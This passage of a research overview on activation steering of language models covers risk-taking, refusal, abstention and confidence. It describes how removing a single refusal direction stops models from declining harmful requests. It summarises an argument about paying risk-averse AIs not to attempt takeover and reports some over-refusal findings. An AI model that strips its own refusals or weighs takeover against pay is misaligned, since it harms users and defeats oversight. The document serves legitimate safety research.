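# Steering risk-taking, caution and confidence inside language models: deployment control, side effects and misuse

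## What activation steering does, and the four dispositions it is used on

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without changing its weights. The operator edits the numbers that pass between the model's layers, usually by adding one fixed vector at each token. This can push a model towards a topic or a mood. It can also change four dispositions that affect how careful a model is: how much risk it takes, how readily it refuses requests, whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know, and how confident it is in the answers it gives. A company might want different settings for a pharmacy helpline and a game. It is still unclear whether steering is dependable enough for this, and whether an attacker could use it to make a model answer or act when it should hold back.

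### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the list is 2,560 numbers long and passes through 36 layers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write out what one layer does to the vector x at a given token:

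x̃ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier tokens)

x(next layer) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attention brings information from earlier in the text into each token's vector. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, then processes each vector separately. Each step adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes this stream as a direct path from input to output that every layer reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

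Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when the model processes "bar" in "The bar closes at 4", nothing at that position can reflect the closing time. The last token of a prompt is therefore the first place where the stream can reflect the whole request, and many steering methods take their readings there. Steering is possible because of the additive design. Later layers work on whatever the stream contains, so a vector the operator adds affects them just as a vector from an earlier layer would.

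The usual reason for expecting one vector to correspond to something like caution is the linear representation hypothesis. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) states this as the idea that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations. A related hypothesis, superposition, holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If that is right, steering along one concept's direction will usually affect other concepts slightly.

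Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, in which every feature has its own clean and universal direction, almost certainly false for these models, though some features behave like directions over a useful range. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, place in the network, definition of the feature and dataset. The phrase "the caution direction" is therefore at best shorthand when none of these is stated.

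### Finding a direction and adding it

The basic recipe starts from two sets of inputs that differ in the behaviour of interest. The operator runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. This is the difference in means. At run time the operator adds the result to the stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v the steering vector and α the strength. A positive α moves the model towards the first set and a negative α away from it.

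Suppose the stream held three numbers per token. Two requests that the model declines give the activations (5, 4, 1) and (3, 6, 3), with mean (4, 5, 2). Two requests that it answers give (0, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 1), with mean (1, 1, 2). The steering vector is the first mean minus the second, v = (3, 4, 0). The third number varies between requests but averages 2 in both sets, so it cancels out.

Suppose a new request has activation h = (2, 1, 6). At α = 1 it becomes (5, 5, 6), which is closer to the activations of the declined requests. At α = 0.5 it becomes (3.5, 3, 6), and at α = −1 it becomes (−1, −3, 6). The later layers then use the altered activation. Choosing α is a separate problem, since too strong a push spoils the text.

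In practice, methods differ mainly in where they read activations and where they add the vector. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and for each token that the chat format places after the user's request, then kept the candidate that did best on a separate validation set. When they added this vector at a single layer, at all token positions, Gemma 7B refused a request for three benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

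The recipe's weak point is the choice of contrast, because any consistent difference between the two sets ends up in the vector. If the harmful requests are also shorter or blunter than the harmless ones, v will partly represent shortness and bluntness. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by pairing multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, filled a shared template in two ways, asking for instance who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that does not exist. Vectors from these matched pairs consistently shifted abstention more than vectors from two separately collected datasets.

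### Removing a direction

An operator may instead want to take a direction out of the stream. Subtracting v does this crudely. In the example v has length 5, so its unit-length version is v̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation h = (2, 1, 6) reaches 2 units along it (0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1). Subtracting the whole of v leaves −3 units, well past zero. Projection removes exactly the amount present:

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

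This gives (2, 1, 6) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 6), which has no component along v̂. An activation that already had none would be unchanged. But zero is not necessarily the normal level. In the example, the mean of the answered requests, (1, 1, 2), has a component of 1.4 units along v̂, so projection takes the model somewhat below its usual level when it answers.

Adding a steering vector and removing it test different claims. According to Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, if adding the vector produces the behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it, and if projecting the vector out suppresses the behaviour, that is evidence that the direction is also necessary. Many steering studies run only the first test, and a vector that passes it may be one of several routes to the same behaviour.

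### Steering with a feature from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives the operator a large catalogue of directions to search, whereas difference in means starts with a behaviour and finds a direction for it. The SAE is a second, much simpler network trained on the model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature values, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

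The simplest way to steer with a feature is to put its decoder direction d in the place of v, as *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) does. The other common way is clamping, which holds the feature at a chosen value c whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen set out the procedure: encode the activation, overwrite the one feature value, decode, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. If the feature's own value was z, all of this comes down to

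h′ = h + (c − z)d

Clamping is thus the steering formula with a strength that depends on the input. If the feature already stands at c, nothing changes.

The best-known demonstrations come from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Clamping a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest natural value made Claude begin to identify itself as the bridge. Another feature responds to errors in code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero. When this feature was clamped high on a correct program, the model invented an error message. Clamping it far below zero on a program with a bug made the model predict the output the program would have given without the bug. This last result is relevant to overcommitment because a single edit made the model proceed as if a visible error were absent.

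*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares refusal steering with steering on a randomly chosen feature, a control that more studies could use. Steering with a feature selected for refusal gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts, while the random feature drove refusals close to zero on safe and unsafe prompts alike. A fall in refusals is therefore poor evidence that someone has found the direction for refusal. Itai and colleagues, however, saw no effect on abstention when they steered with random vectors, so the problem seems to vary with the set-up.

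### How the method developed, and who can use it

Researchers had shifted image generators along a "smile" direction by 2016, and early work on language models found each steering vector by a separate optimisation. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. It subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love", and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations in later runs. A vector for weddings made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of completions at the best layer, against about 2% without it. Panickssery and colleagues found that a single pair of prompts gave erratic results across behaviours and prompts. Their contrastive activation addition, published in December 2023, averages over hundreds of pairs, and they tested it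 on seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without steering, 0.86 at strength +1 and 0.56 at −1. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, barely changed under the positive vector. In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that one direction largely governed refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped them refusing many harmful ones. Later studies, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), complicate this single-direction account.

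Steering requires access to a model's activations. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared confidence in four models but steered only Gemma 3 27B, whose weights they could run themselves. They reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface, which returned text and token probabilities but gave no access to the model's layers. An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot has no more access than this and can adjust only the prompt. Developers can steer their own closed models, as Anthropic did with Claude. Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can also steer it, including a company that hosts it for others. A host could offer its customers a steering control and would set its limits.

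For those who have access, the method takes little compute. Cooper Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Steering Without Side Effects* that it requires about one addition per number in the stream at each steered layer, and that a server can apply a different vector to every request in a batch. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

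### Four dispositions in one purchase

An assistant that buys things with its user's card might be asked to buy a laptop. A new one costs $600 and will work. A used one costs $400, but there is a 20% chance that it arrives broken and can't be returned. The user would then have to buy the new one too, for a total of $1,000. Buying used costs $520 on average.

The assistant's choice depends on its risk appetite. If it pays $600, it gives up $80 of expected saving for certainty. Economists measure risk appetite with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values as much as a given gamble. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) uses choices such as $3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of $4,000. That gamble is worth $3,200 on average, so an agent is risk-averse if its certainty equivalent is below $3,200 and risk-seeking if it is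 above.

An assistant refuses when it could do what the user asks but declines because doing so is wrong or forbidden, such as paying with a card found in the street. If the user asks whether the previous owner replaced the battery and the listing has no information about it, answering would do no harm, but the assistant doesn't know the answer and should abstain. It should also hold back, or ask which one the user means, if the user wants "the 14-inch one" and the shop stocks two. Itai and colleagues treat all three cases as abstention, caused by harm, missing knowledge and ambiguity respectively, so in their usage refusal is one kind of abstention. Like the first two examples, *RefusalBench* (2025) distinguishes declining on policy grounds from declining because the information is unreliable.

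Confidence is different again, because it is an estimate and not yet a decision. If the assistant tells the user that an old charger will fit, its internal confidence is the probability that its output distribution gives to that answer, which might be 0.6. Its stated confidence is how sure it says it is, which might be 95%. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested how well each separates right answers from wrong ones in four models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibrated internal confidence scored between 0.62 and 0.80. Stated confidence scored between 0.53 and 0.65, and usually predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

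A model can be high on one of these dispositions and low on another. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 impossible coding requests. The models abstained poorly, inventing code in 54% of their responses and refusing in 31%. But they almost never over-refused, with only one wrongful refusal in 1,547 responses to solvable tasks. An operator who looked only at over-refusal would have thought the models well adjusted.

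A model's actions can also fail to match its stated confidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of ten points, answering is better than abstaining only above about 91% confidence. On a very hard exam with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% but mostly answered anyway, and only 19% of its choices were consistent with its reported confidence. The experiment relies on stated confidence, and the researchers acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better. Even so, a user who expected the model to be as cautious as its reports implied would have been wrong.

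There are signs of the same separation inside models. In Llama 3.2 3B, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds one readable signal for whether an attempted answer is correct and an independent one for whether the model abstains. The separation is not clear in Qwen3, so it may not be general. Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a two-stage decision in which the model forms a confidence and then compares it with a threshold. A steering vector that makes a model abstain more often might have lowered the confidence or raised the threshold, and an operator cannot tell which from the number of abstentions alone.

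## Deciding what setting is wanted

An operator who asks for a "more cautious" shopping assistant has not said how cautious it should be. The assistant could pay $80 or $300 extra to avoid the gamble on the used laptop. It could tell the user that the old charger fits when it is 60% sure, or wait until it is 95% sure. Until the operator picks numbers, nobody can say whether a steering vector is too weak or too strong. Decision theory supplies one number for choosing among gambles and another for deciding whether to answer.

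### Putting a number on risk appetite

The standard explanation of risk aversion is diminishing marginal utility. Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome, and the agent chooses whatever gives the highest utility on average. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, losing $50 lowers utility more than winning $50 raises it. The agent will then accept a guaranteed amount smaller than a gamble's average payoff instead of taking the gamble.

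How much less depends on how fast the utility curve flattens. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) sets this with a single number:

u(x) = −exp(−αx)

Here x is an amount of money and α is the coefficient of risk aversion, which has nothing to do with the steering strength that shares its letter. Utility is always negative and climbs towards zero as x grows, sooner if α is large. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use α = 0.01 per dollar and a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing as their running example. The flip's average utility is

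0.5 × (−exp(−1)) + 0.5 × (−exp(0)) = −0.684

A sure amount x is as good as the flip when exp(−0.01x) = 0.684, so x = −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. This is the flip's certainty equivalent. The flip pays $50 on average, so the agent gives up about $12 for certainty. It prefers a sure $39 to the flip, and the flip to a sure $37.

The same agent's caution depends heavily on the stakes. It values a flip for $10 at $4.88, just under the average of $5. It values a flip for $1,000 and a flip for a billion dollars at $69 each, because its utility cannot rise above zero however large the prize. In the laptop example, buying new and buying used are equally good at an α of about 0.0022, and above that the assistant buys new. At α = 0.01 it would pay up to $840 to avoid a gamble that costs $520 on average, which few customers would want. An operator can ask customers which option they prefer and work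 out the α that fits their answers.

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend CARA as a target for AI systems in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). Its main attraction is that an agent's choices do not depend on how much it already owns, so a tester can check them against the target without knowing the agent's bank balance or what it expects to receive later. Most people, by contrast, take a $100 bet more readily when they are rich.

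### Working out when to answer

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − c(1 − p)

This is positive exactly when p > c/(1 + c). With c = 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, with c = 9 it is 90%, and with c = 0 the model should always guess. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to classify.

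Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers have in effect been tuning their models for c = 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that abstains. They propose that the prompt should state a threshold t and a matching penalty of t/(1 − t). (Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

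Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty c on real harm, but consider that impractical for a general benchmark because harm varies with the application and the user. A company with a single application can do this more easily. If a pharmacy judges that a wrong answer about a dose does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, it would set c at 19, which gives a confidence threshold of 95%. A game developer who thinks wrong hints do little harm might set c at 0.25 and let the model answer at 20% confidence. For assistants that answer from a store of documents, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets the penalty at 4, which gives a threshold of 80%.

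Abstaining may also lose points. If it loses d points, the threshold for answering falls to (c − d)/(1 + c). Suppose a caller whom the helpline turns away waits an hour for a pharmacist, and the company counts that wait as one point lost. With c = 3, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%. Leaving d out overstates a model's score by d points each time it abstains.

### Measures that catch both errors

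A single rate is easy to improve by making the opposite error more often, so Itai and colleagues report two. The abstention rate is the share of questions requiring abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A model that declines every question scores 100% on both, which is the best possible abstention rate but the worst possible over-abstention rate.

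These two rates need questions that someone has sorted in advance into answerable and unanswerable. Many questions are just hard, and for those the useful pair is coverage and accuracy on the answered questions. Suppose a model can follow any of three policies on the same 100 questions:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Points at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
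| Answer everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% | −60 |
| Answer when fairly sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 90% | 30 |
| Answer only the surest | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 10 |

The top row scores best on right answers as a share of all 100 questions. The bottom row scores best on accuracy when answering and on the share of all questions answered wrongly, often called the hallucination rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that each such score implicitly assigns a value to abstention. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random. The paper instead plots the error rate at every level of coverage, so that a better method has fewer errors at the same coverage.

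For an operator who has settled on a threshold t, Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gives a convenient formula. On a scale where a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, a policy's gain over never answering is

coverage × (accuracy − t)

The gain in the middle row is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.75) = 0.075 per question. A model whose accuracy when answering is below t loses more the more it answers, so it would do better to abstain.

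Confidence has to be measured separately. To compute calibration error, a tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 at 60% confidence and gets 80% right. The gaps are 15 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 17 points. A tester who compared only the model's average confidence, 78%, with its overall accuracy, 77%, would miss this error because the overconfident and underconfident answers nearly cancel out. A low calibration error isn't enough either, because a model that reported 77% for every answer would have an error of zero, but its confidence would be no help in deciding which questions to decline.

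With gambles, the two opposite errors are chasing long shots and taking small, nearly certain payoffs. Dhoot and colleagues measure both with a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that had already been used to test steering. In one item the model has $70,000 in the bank. Option A gives an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, and option B gives a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the chosen gamble fails, the model loses its $70,000. Option A is worth about $14,000 on average and option B about $679,000. The benchmark counts A as correct and B as "rebelling", because at such amounts an agent with α = 0.01 cares about almost nothing except the chance of the loss, which is 14% for A and 22% for B. Separate items measure how often a model "steals", which means taking a more probable but much smaller payoff that the same agent would pass up. A high score shows that a model matches this particular α, but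 an operator deploying a model as a shopping assistant or fund manager may want a very different one.

### Where unsteered models stand

Steering starts from the model's existing disposition. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (November 2026) made the broadest recent measurements in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They gave nine models choices between a sure amount and a fifty-fifty gamble, and varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent, the point where it switched from one to the other. In the basic task, the gamble paid 20 game tokens or nothing. A certainty equivalent of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral in this task because the offers went up in whole tokens.

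OpenAI's full-size models moved from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. Newer models also gave steadier answers when the researchers reworded the question. Both changes probably happened because the newer models calculate the average payoffs and choose the option with the higher one. The wording doesn't change the result of that calculation. Older models could also do it, but the story around the gamble more often led them to choose against the result.

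Claude Opus 5 is an exception. It was clearly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, including a pension fund for teachers and a choice about its own autonomy, and its answers varied more with wording than those of the other three frontier models tested. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a human. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that the main analysis excludes it. It refused the autonomy question on 89% of attempts when the gamble came first and on 1% when the sure option did. A risk vector would be the wrong fix for these refusals, because it targets the model's attitude to risk rather than its tendency to refuse.

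One arm of this benchmark uses "steering" to describe a prize, and the researchers edited no activations. They told the model that the tokens it won would determine how strongly its future responses, or another AI's, would be steered towards helpfulness. Attaching a prize of any kind reliably shifted models' choices in 20 of 42 comparisons, and in 18 of those the models became more cautious, choosing the sure amount more often.

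The results on stakes are the hardest to reconcile with a single setting. When the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average for a sure amount at $10 and about 15% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero to about 8%. No single α fits this pattern. An agent with α = 0.04 would match the 5% at $10 but would already give up 48% at $1,000. Steering a model towards CARA therefore means changing how its caution grows with the stakes as well as how cautious it is on average, and a test at one bet size could not show whether that had worked. The benchmark is also limited to even odds and hypothetical choices, and a model that prefers a small sure amount may dislike risk or may put little value on having more.

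Training for safety seems to be one source of caution. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) put 50 models through five tasks, 100 times each, and found that models rated higher for ethics and safety tended to be more risk-averse. To test whether the link was causal, they fine-tuned five models to be harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its risk appetite by 2% to 8%, and the caution persisted when a prompt asked the model to be bolder. This seems to conflict with the drift towards neutrality that Mikaelson and colleagues report, since developers still train models for safety. But Ouyang and colleagues isolated one kind of training in older models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, whereas successive commercial models differ in many ways at once. Safety training may make models more cautious while something else, perhaps better and more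 habitual calculation, has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

Unsteered models are also poor at adjusting how readily they answer. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stating the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. In eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the change ranged from −0.6 to +4.8 points. On 40% of the questions, one version declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if its beliefs stayed the same. Larger commercial models do somewhat better. Moon reports a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier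 models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% all four would still have scored higher by never answering.

Given the jump from 20% to 91%, a steering vector that makes a model abstain far more often may have done no more than that one line of text, which made "I abstain" easy to write. To show that the vector controls the threshold, a study has to report which questions the model stopped answering and how accurate it is on the rest.

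### Reasons to move the setting, in both directions

The most obvious reason to want more caution is that mistakes cost money or hurt people. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* notes that an agent with a reckless attitude to risk can also expose its developer to legal and reputational liability. The paper considers whose attitude an agent should have, and distinguishes agents that act as a proxy for their user from off-the-shelf tools. A proxy would need its user's α, while an off-the-shelf tool needs a setting that its developer can defend to all its users and to anyone else its gambles affect.

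Too much caution also does harm, but the harm is harder to see because it consists of missed opportunities. Ouyang and colleagues had models read transcripts of companies' earnings calls and forecast how much each company would invest. Light or moderate safety training sometimes improved the forecasts, but models with heavy safety training consistently forecast too little investment. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a fund manager who tests a model on a small sum, finds it risk-neutral, and then gives it the whole portfolio. If the model becomes more risk-averse as the stakes grow, the manager could miss out on millions in returns without seeing a bad trade.

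### The case for AIs that are risk-averse about resources

Thornley and MacAskill also want caution as a safeguard against AIs that end up with goals their developers did not intend. They argue that if such an AI were risk-averse, a developer could offer it less in return for cooperating. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing control of everything, and gets nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral about resources, the attempt is worth half of everything to it, so a developer would have to offer more than half to make cooperation the better choice.

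Now suppose the AI has CARA preferences with α = 0.01 per dollar, and believes there is a 51% chance that the developer will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. We can write utility as 1 − exp(−αx), which ranks gambles the same way but runs from zero to one. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.5, however large the prize. Cooperating is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the developer would have to offer about $3.94 million, which is still affordable for a powerful system. In general, some payment will work as long as the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling.

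The same arithmetic sets an upper limit on α. An AI with α = 0.01 prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but a much more risk-averse one would steal the $10. For this reason, the benchmark Dhoot and colleagues use when training models towards a written risk-averse character counts stealing as well as rebelling.

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI this timid could still do work that involves risk, because the aversion should apply only to the AI's own resources. Most hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own money, and their employers design bonuses that get them to take sensible risks with the fund's. The distinction matters to an operator who steers, because the laptop assistant is spending its user's money, and a vector for general caution could easily affect how it treats both that money and its own.

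The argument also fails for an AI that is nearly certain of winning, since no promise of payment can then be more credible than success. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect weaker AIs to come first and think developers could pay those AIs to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe. Outsiders might also try to hire the AI, but risk aversion helps prevent this. If the AI gives the developer's $394 a 51% chance of arriving and an outsider's offer at most a 50% chance, the outsider cannot persuade it by offering more.

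Thornley and MacAskill's answer is less complete for catastrophes. A CARA agent will give up enormous gains to avoid a tiny chance of a terrible outcome, so it might disobey any instruction that it thinks raises that chance. Payment reduces the problem, because an AI with some resources can soften a catastrophe even if it can't prevent one. But if an instruction multiplied a very small risk by 1,000, the AI would comply only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it would have its payment to spend when the catastrophe came. They conclude that developers should not combine CARA with a goal such as maximising human welfare without constraints.

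One argument favors the opposite setting, risk neutrality. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover that was likely to fail, and governments would find a failed attempt much harder to dismiss than an AI that had accepted a few hundred dollars, though some attempts might succeed.

The objection that matters most for steering is about generalisation. Thornley and MacAskill list a steering vector for risk aversion among several candidate methods, most of which involve training. Whichever method a developer chooses, the evidence that it works will come from modest bets, but it also has to work when a model is choosing whether to try to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is more likely to generalise than most goals, because the utility function is simple and even a loose approximation would give some protection. They suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing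 on prizes of up to $100,000. They concede that the gap between these prizes and world takeover is huge, and no developer can safely close it by offering a model a real chance of takeover.

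## Steering how much risk a model takes in choices

Suppose an operator adds a steering vector to the shopping assistant, and it now buys the used laptop instead of the new one. The assistant's preferences may have changed, so that it is more willing to accept a 20% chance of paying $1,000. Its perception of risk may have changed, so that it treats 20% as a smaller chance than it is. Or the vector may make it favour a certain kind of option, such as whichever the prompt lists second or describes with a percentage.

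A single purchase doesn't show which explanation is right, but further questions could. An assistant with a changed perception of risk would mislead a user who asked how likely the used laptop was to break. An assistant biased towards one kind of option might buy the used laptop even if it cost $650 and the new one cost $600, which makes no sense however much risk the buyer will accept. An assistant whose preference alone had changed would do neither. Studies of risk steering seldom run such direct checks, so readers usually have to infer the explanation from how the researchers built the vector and what else it changed.

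### Mapping which gambles a model likes

Zhu and colleagues start from a model's own choices. They show Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, two gambles that each pay $0, $50 or $100 and differ only in the probabilities. They keep the gamble the model picks, replace the other with a new one drawn at random, shuffle the order and ask again, repeating this for 3,000 choices. The prompt never mentions earlier choices.

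The result is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the current state, here the gamble that the model last kept. Write π(z) for how much the model likes gamble z, and suppose it prefers a new gamble z′ to the current one with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

If the model's preference for the new gamble is three times as strong as for the current one, it switches 75% of the time. If the current gamble is the one it prefers by that ratio, it switches 25% of the time. In the long run, the chain spends three times as long on the preferred gamble, because moves in the two directions balance only at that ratio (1 × 0.75 = 3 × 0.25). The gambles the model keeps are therefore concentrated where its preference is strongest, and the researchers smooth them into a map of its preferences across all possible gambles.

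The map for Gemma-2-9B resembles neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of how people choose between gambles. A single coefficient of risk aversion would therefore describe this model poorly, even without steering.

### Turning the map into a vector

Next the researchers show the model each gamble alone, ask for one word on how much it appeals, and record the activations. They use Lasso regression to predict each gamble's value on the map from its activations. Lasso penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero, so the prediction relies on relatively few activation values. The weights, scaled to length one, are the steering vector.

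This procedure measures how strongly the model prefers a gamble, not how risky the gamble is. For example, one possible gamble is a certain $100, which carries no risk, but a model that prefers more money should rank it highest. The vector therefore probably mixes expected payoff with attitude to risk. Zhu and colleagues call positive steering risk-seeking, but only the vector's effect on choices can support that label.

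They compare it with two other vectors. To get the first, they ask the model how much of a $100 stake it would pay to play each gamble, treat the answer as a certainty equivalent, and run the same regression. To get the second, they average the activations on 20 words such as "danger" and "gamble" and subtract the average on 19 words such as "safety" and "guarantee". The risky list includes "loss" and the safe list includes "gain", so this vector will partly represent the difference between bad and good outcomes.

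If choices and certainty equivalents measured the same trait, their vectors should be similar. They are similar only near the output. The correlation is 0.64 at layer 41, close to zero at layer 10, and −0.63 at layer 1.

### The test on four gambles

The main test uses choices that psychologists have studied for decades. The model chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, and between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. It then makes the same two choices with losses instead of gains. The researchers add each vector at strengths from −900 to +900 and measure the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B".

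The word-list vector barely changed the choices. Both vectors fitted to behaviour changed them in the intended direction, towards the gamble at positive strengths and towards the sure amount at negative ones. All three vectors had the same length and the researchers used the same strengths, so how strongly they steered the model can't explain the difference. The fitted vectors also worked for much larger amounts and for losses, although the gambles used to build them paid at most $100 and involved no losses.

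However, the test used only four items, and the researchers chose the best layer for each vector by its effect on those same items, which makes the effects look larger than they would on new ones. Each item offers a choice between a gamble and a sure amount, so a vector that favoured any option containing the word "chance" would produce the same result as one that increased the model's appetite for risk. In the example prompt, the gamble is option A. If it was option A in every item, a bias towards the letter A would also count as risk-seeking.

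A stronger test would measure certainty equivalents, as Mikaelson and colleagues did for unsteered models, to show operators how many dollars a given steering strength shifts them. It would also include gambles that are worse in every respect than the sure option, such as an 80% chance of $2,000 against a sure $3,000. Choosing such a gamble would indicate a bias, since no level of risk tolerance would explain it.

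The researchers learned little from trying to repeat the choice result in a second model, Gemma-2-2B. This smaller model of the same family chose the risky option with 100% probability in all four items before any steering, and the vectors had almost no effect on it. The finding about choices therefore comes from one model.

### Choosing a risk and rating one

Zhu and colleagues also asked the steered models to rate 150 real-life risks from 1 to 7, such as bungee jumping, betting on horses and trusting a stranger with personal information. The vector fitted to choices moved the ratings more than the other two did, in both directions and in both sizes of Gemma. The word-list vector did much better on ratings than on choices, and moved ratings more than the certainty-equivalent vector in three of four comparisons. Words about danger seem to give a direction that affects how dangerous the model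 judges something to be but has little effect on what it chooses.

The best layer to steer also differed between choosing gambles and rating risks. For the vector fitted to choices, it was layer 39 for choosing and layer 8 for rating. The other two vectors also had their largest effect on ratings at an earlier layer than their largest effect on choices. Zhu and colleagues compare this to people, who perceive a situation before they decide about it. Another explanation is possible for the choices. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so a vector added at layer 39 passes through almost no further processing and may act fairly directly on whether the model writes "A" or "B". Under either explanation, steering at layer 39 may change the model's choices without a matching change in its judgement of risk.

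In a third test, the researchers steered the model's final layer while it completed sentences such as "I think riding a motorcycle". With the choice-fitted vector at +900, the model called riding "a very exhilarating experience", and at −900 it wrote that riding "is not for everyone". The certainty-equivalent vector did the reverse on this sentence. The setting meant to make the model risk-averse produced "is absolutely amazing", while with the risk-seeking setting the model mentioned the dangers. These are single samples, but they show that a vector that works on gambles can have the opposite of its intended effect in prose.

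### Vectors from choices and vectors from descriptions

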